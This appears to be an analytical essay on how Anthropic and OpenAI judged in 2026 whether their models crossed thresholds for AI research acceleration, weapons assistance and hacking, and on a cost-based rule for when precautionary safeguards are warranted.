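| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Ratio | If the newest score is wrong by 3 points either way |
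|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 2 months | 3.4 | 2.2 to 4.6 |

With so few record-setting models, one score largely determines whether the ratio is above 2. That score was also the least certain, because most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Another reason for caution is that, in Ho and colleagues' simulations, a similar two-line test raised an alarm in 38% of runs with no real change.

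Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the scale 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This helps show whether a handful of benchmarks are responsible for a model's score. But leaving out only a fifth of the benchmarks understates how much the score would vary with a different set. For a simple average, it produces error bars about half as wide as they should be if the benchmarks are treated as a random sample of possible tests. The AECI isn't a simple average, but its error bars are probably too narrow as well. Resampling also can't correct a bias common to most of the benchmarks, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

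As another check, Anthropic ran a walk-forward analysis. It refitted the scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. This is a good test for the problem that Ho and colleagues suspected, where the first model to do well on a new benchmark gets too high a score until others catch up. Anthropic doesn't report what the analysis found, only that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method.

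### Four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but gave four reasons to think that AI had not doubled it.

| Anthropic's reason | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| People made the advances behind the gains, without much help from AI | Almost nothing, since the details are confidential |
| The bend reflects any help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution comes later | The logic |
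| A fourfold gain in staff productivity does not double progress | The arithmetic, but not Anthropic's own assumptions |
| Early claims of major contributions by the model shrank on closer inspection | Nothing about the individual cases |

The most direct of these reasons is that people made the advances, but Anthropic admits that it is also the one the company can least support in public. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and gave outside reviewers some further details. The fourth reason also relies on confidential cases, and Anthropic notes a selection bias in it, because the company followed up claims that the model had made a large contribution but could not follow up contributions that nobody had noticed.

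The argument about earlier models is correct about the timing. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one. The argument is therefore reassuring only if AI played little part in the bend, which Anthropic has to establish from the confidential interviews.

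The productivity argument is the easiest to examine. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic later explained in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that this estimate came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Anthropic calculated that a gain of this size produced a progress multiplier below 2, and that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold.

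Redwood Research gets a very different answer. It assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs. It also assumes that research depends on both labor and computing power. If staff work $L$ times as fast with the same computing power, then

$$\text{speed of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{a} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

where $a$ measures how much research speeds up when people do. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, and it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

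| Value of $a$ | Speed of progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 times |

A true fourfold speed-up would be close to the threshold under Redwood's best guess for $a$, and past it if $a$ is 0.7. For the threshold to require a fortyfold speed-up, $a$ would have to be about 0.25, slightly outside Redwood's range. Anthropic may have a good reason for using such a low value, but it published neither the value nor the model behind it.

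But Redwood doesn't believe the fourfold figure. It guesses that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having all its staff work 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula speeds up progress by only 18%. It also notes that "four times as productive" could mean several things. For example, a person who would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI may have chosen much of that work because AI made it easy. Redwood's criticism therefore weakens Anthropic's argument more than its conclusion, which was probably right in April.

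### The index and the decision after April

The Opus 4.7 card, published later that month, placed the new model 1.0 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview. The trend's slope was by then about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead of it. The Opus 4.7 result was consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-off jump, but it was weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because the two models were announced only nine days apart.

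Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, since it did not set a record. The same applies to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June. Anthropic said that neither model advanced its capability frontier. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either and was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The April and September decisions were therefore made against different thresholds. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the risk from automated research as still "low", but with less conviction, because the best task-based tests had saturated.

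Anthropic wrote on September 1 that Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends. This is only limited reassurance, because models can stay on a trend that has already steepened and still cross a threshold. On September 22, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI in its measures for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi adds that the estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in a card for a smaller Haiku model.

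### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redacted study of November 5, drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's main estimate, that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR had scores for unreleased models, which earlier estimates left out.

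The interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

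METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. If AI did cause 80% of it, the total ratio has to reach 2.25 before AI's share alone amounts to a doubling. The next table takes METR's interval at face value, with half the probability on each side of 1.9.

| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Slope ratio needed | Chance that the true ratio is higher |
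|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 20% |
| Half | 3.0 | 1% |

The index can't show which row applies. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which partly supports Anthropic's explanation in April. It also thinks AI's contribution has grown since then.

Staff polls again gave much higher numbers than the index. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Under Redwood's formula and Redwood's best guess for $a$, a true twelvefold speed-up would make progress almost three times as fast, above the top of METR's interval. The staff were probably overestimating their productivity, or answering a different question from the one the formula requires.

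In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

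The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed in tone. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Readers of the public version could tell that the best estimate was below 2, but not how close it was.

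Outsiders still can't check most of this, because the redactions cover more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Four days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

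### Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. In the April wording, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

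Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and it applied the safeguards anyway. It decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and in telling good plans from bad ones. In a trial where biology graduates used the model to construct a catastrophic scenario, none produced a plan without critical flaws, although experts working on the same problem consistently produced largely feasible plans.

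Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of CB-2, many models already gave "significant help", because they made expert teams generally more productive. It chose a stricter reading, which requires help equivalent to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and revised the wording in August. The stricter reading is sensible, since a threshold that every model has crossed can't guide decisions. But Anthropic chose it while deciding whether its own model had crossed the threshold. In September it judged that both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

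### OpenAI's decisions on hacking ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for hacking. A model at the "High" level removes bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the "Critical" level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for those at the Critical level.

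On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a restricted version two days later.

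| Date in 2026 | Model | Classification | Basis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Could not rule it out | Released with High safeguards |
| August 7 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical | Could not rule it out | Paused internal work under weaker controls |
| September 1 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Further tests | Restricted the full hacking abilities |

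OpenAI's precaution in August clearly succeeded, because waiting for confirmation would have let work on a Critical model continue under weaker controls for another 25 days. The February decision is much harder to judge, because OpenAI treated the model as High without definitive evidence, and it may not have been High.

Outsiders can check only part of the September decision. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that it is very good at attacking known flaws, but the Critical level concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Its 39% score on the version rebuilt with recent flaws is more relevant but doesn't establish whether Astra reaches that level. To confirm the decision independently, outsiders would need access to the unrestricted model and permission to test it against realistic targets.

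### When precaution is worth its cost

"Cannot rule out" isn't a usable rule by itself, because no test reduces a probability to zero. A cut-off based on the relative costs of misses and false alarms works better. Safeguards are worth applying once the exceedance probability passes

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, $p^*$ is 1/51, or about 2%. If 100 systems each have a 2% chance of being above the threshold, applying safeguards to all of them produces about 98 false alarms, while applying them to none produces about two misses, which are as bad as 100 false alarms.

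With a cut-off of 2% and roughly normal errors, a developer can delay safeguards only while its best estimate is at least 2.06 standard deviations below the threshold. The table applies this rule to a threshold on the ECI, assuming the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Points below the threshold at which safeguards begin | How long before the expected crossing |
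|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.1 | 3.5 months |
| 5 points | 10.3 | 9 months |

Limited evidence therefore calls for earlier safeguards. A developer that improves its tests enough to cut the standard deviation from 5 points to 2 can wait about five months longer to add them, so the rule gives developers a reason to improve their evaluations. If a rule instead requires proof that a system has crossed the threshold, a developer with poor tests can delay safeguards longer than one with good tests.

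The cut-off also determines how strong the reassuring evidence must be. To lower a 20% probability to 2%, a result must be about 12 times as likely if the model is below the threshold as if it is above. A saturated test doesn't provide evidence that strong, and a survey of 18 staff probably doesn't either. By this standard, the 20% to 40% chance implied by the first two rows of the METR table would have justified safeguards long before anyone could establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

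A fair objection to such a rule is that it may trigger on every new model. The newest system is usually the most capable and the least tested, so the probability that it exceeds a threshold within reach will seldom be below 2%. If every release gets the same classification, people can no longer use it to tell which systems are dangerous. The safeguards also burden legitimate users. Filters as broad as Claude Fable 5's could hinder medical researchers and people defending networks.

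The objection has less force if each safeguard has its own cut-off. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so it may be reasonable to treat a miss as 50 times as bad as needless monitoring and start monitoring at a probability of 2%. Stopping development is a much larger burden. If a miss is only twice as bad as a needless stop, the cut-off is 33%, and a probability between 20% and 40% doesn't clearly justify stopping. Developers can also make a precaution temporary by naming the test that would end it. For example, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January to strengthen security and alignment standards, and that it may extend the delay if progress is poor.

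The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the damage from a miss, the cut-off rises from 2% to about 4%, and a developer may need a different safeguard instead of an earlier one. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered a gap in its weapons filters that had lasted eleven months. During that time, a correct classification would have given less protection than the company believed.

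Developers and the public may also weigh the errors differently. A developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and delays, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at 2%. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm from a miss would use a ratio of 5 to 1 and a cut-off of 17%. It could then honestly estimate a 10% probability that a system exceeds the threshold and still withhold safeguards that the public would want. If developers published the probability along with the verdict, others could apply their own cut-off, but in its April decision Anthropic gave only a verdict and a statement that its confidence had fallen.
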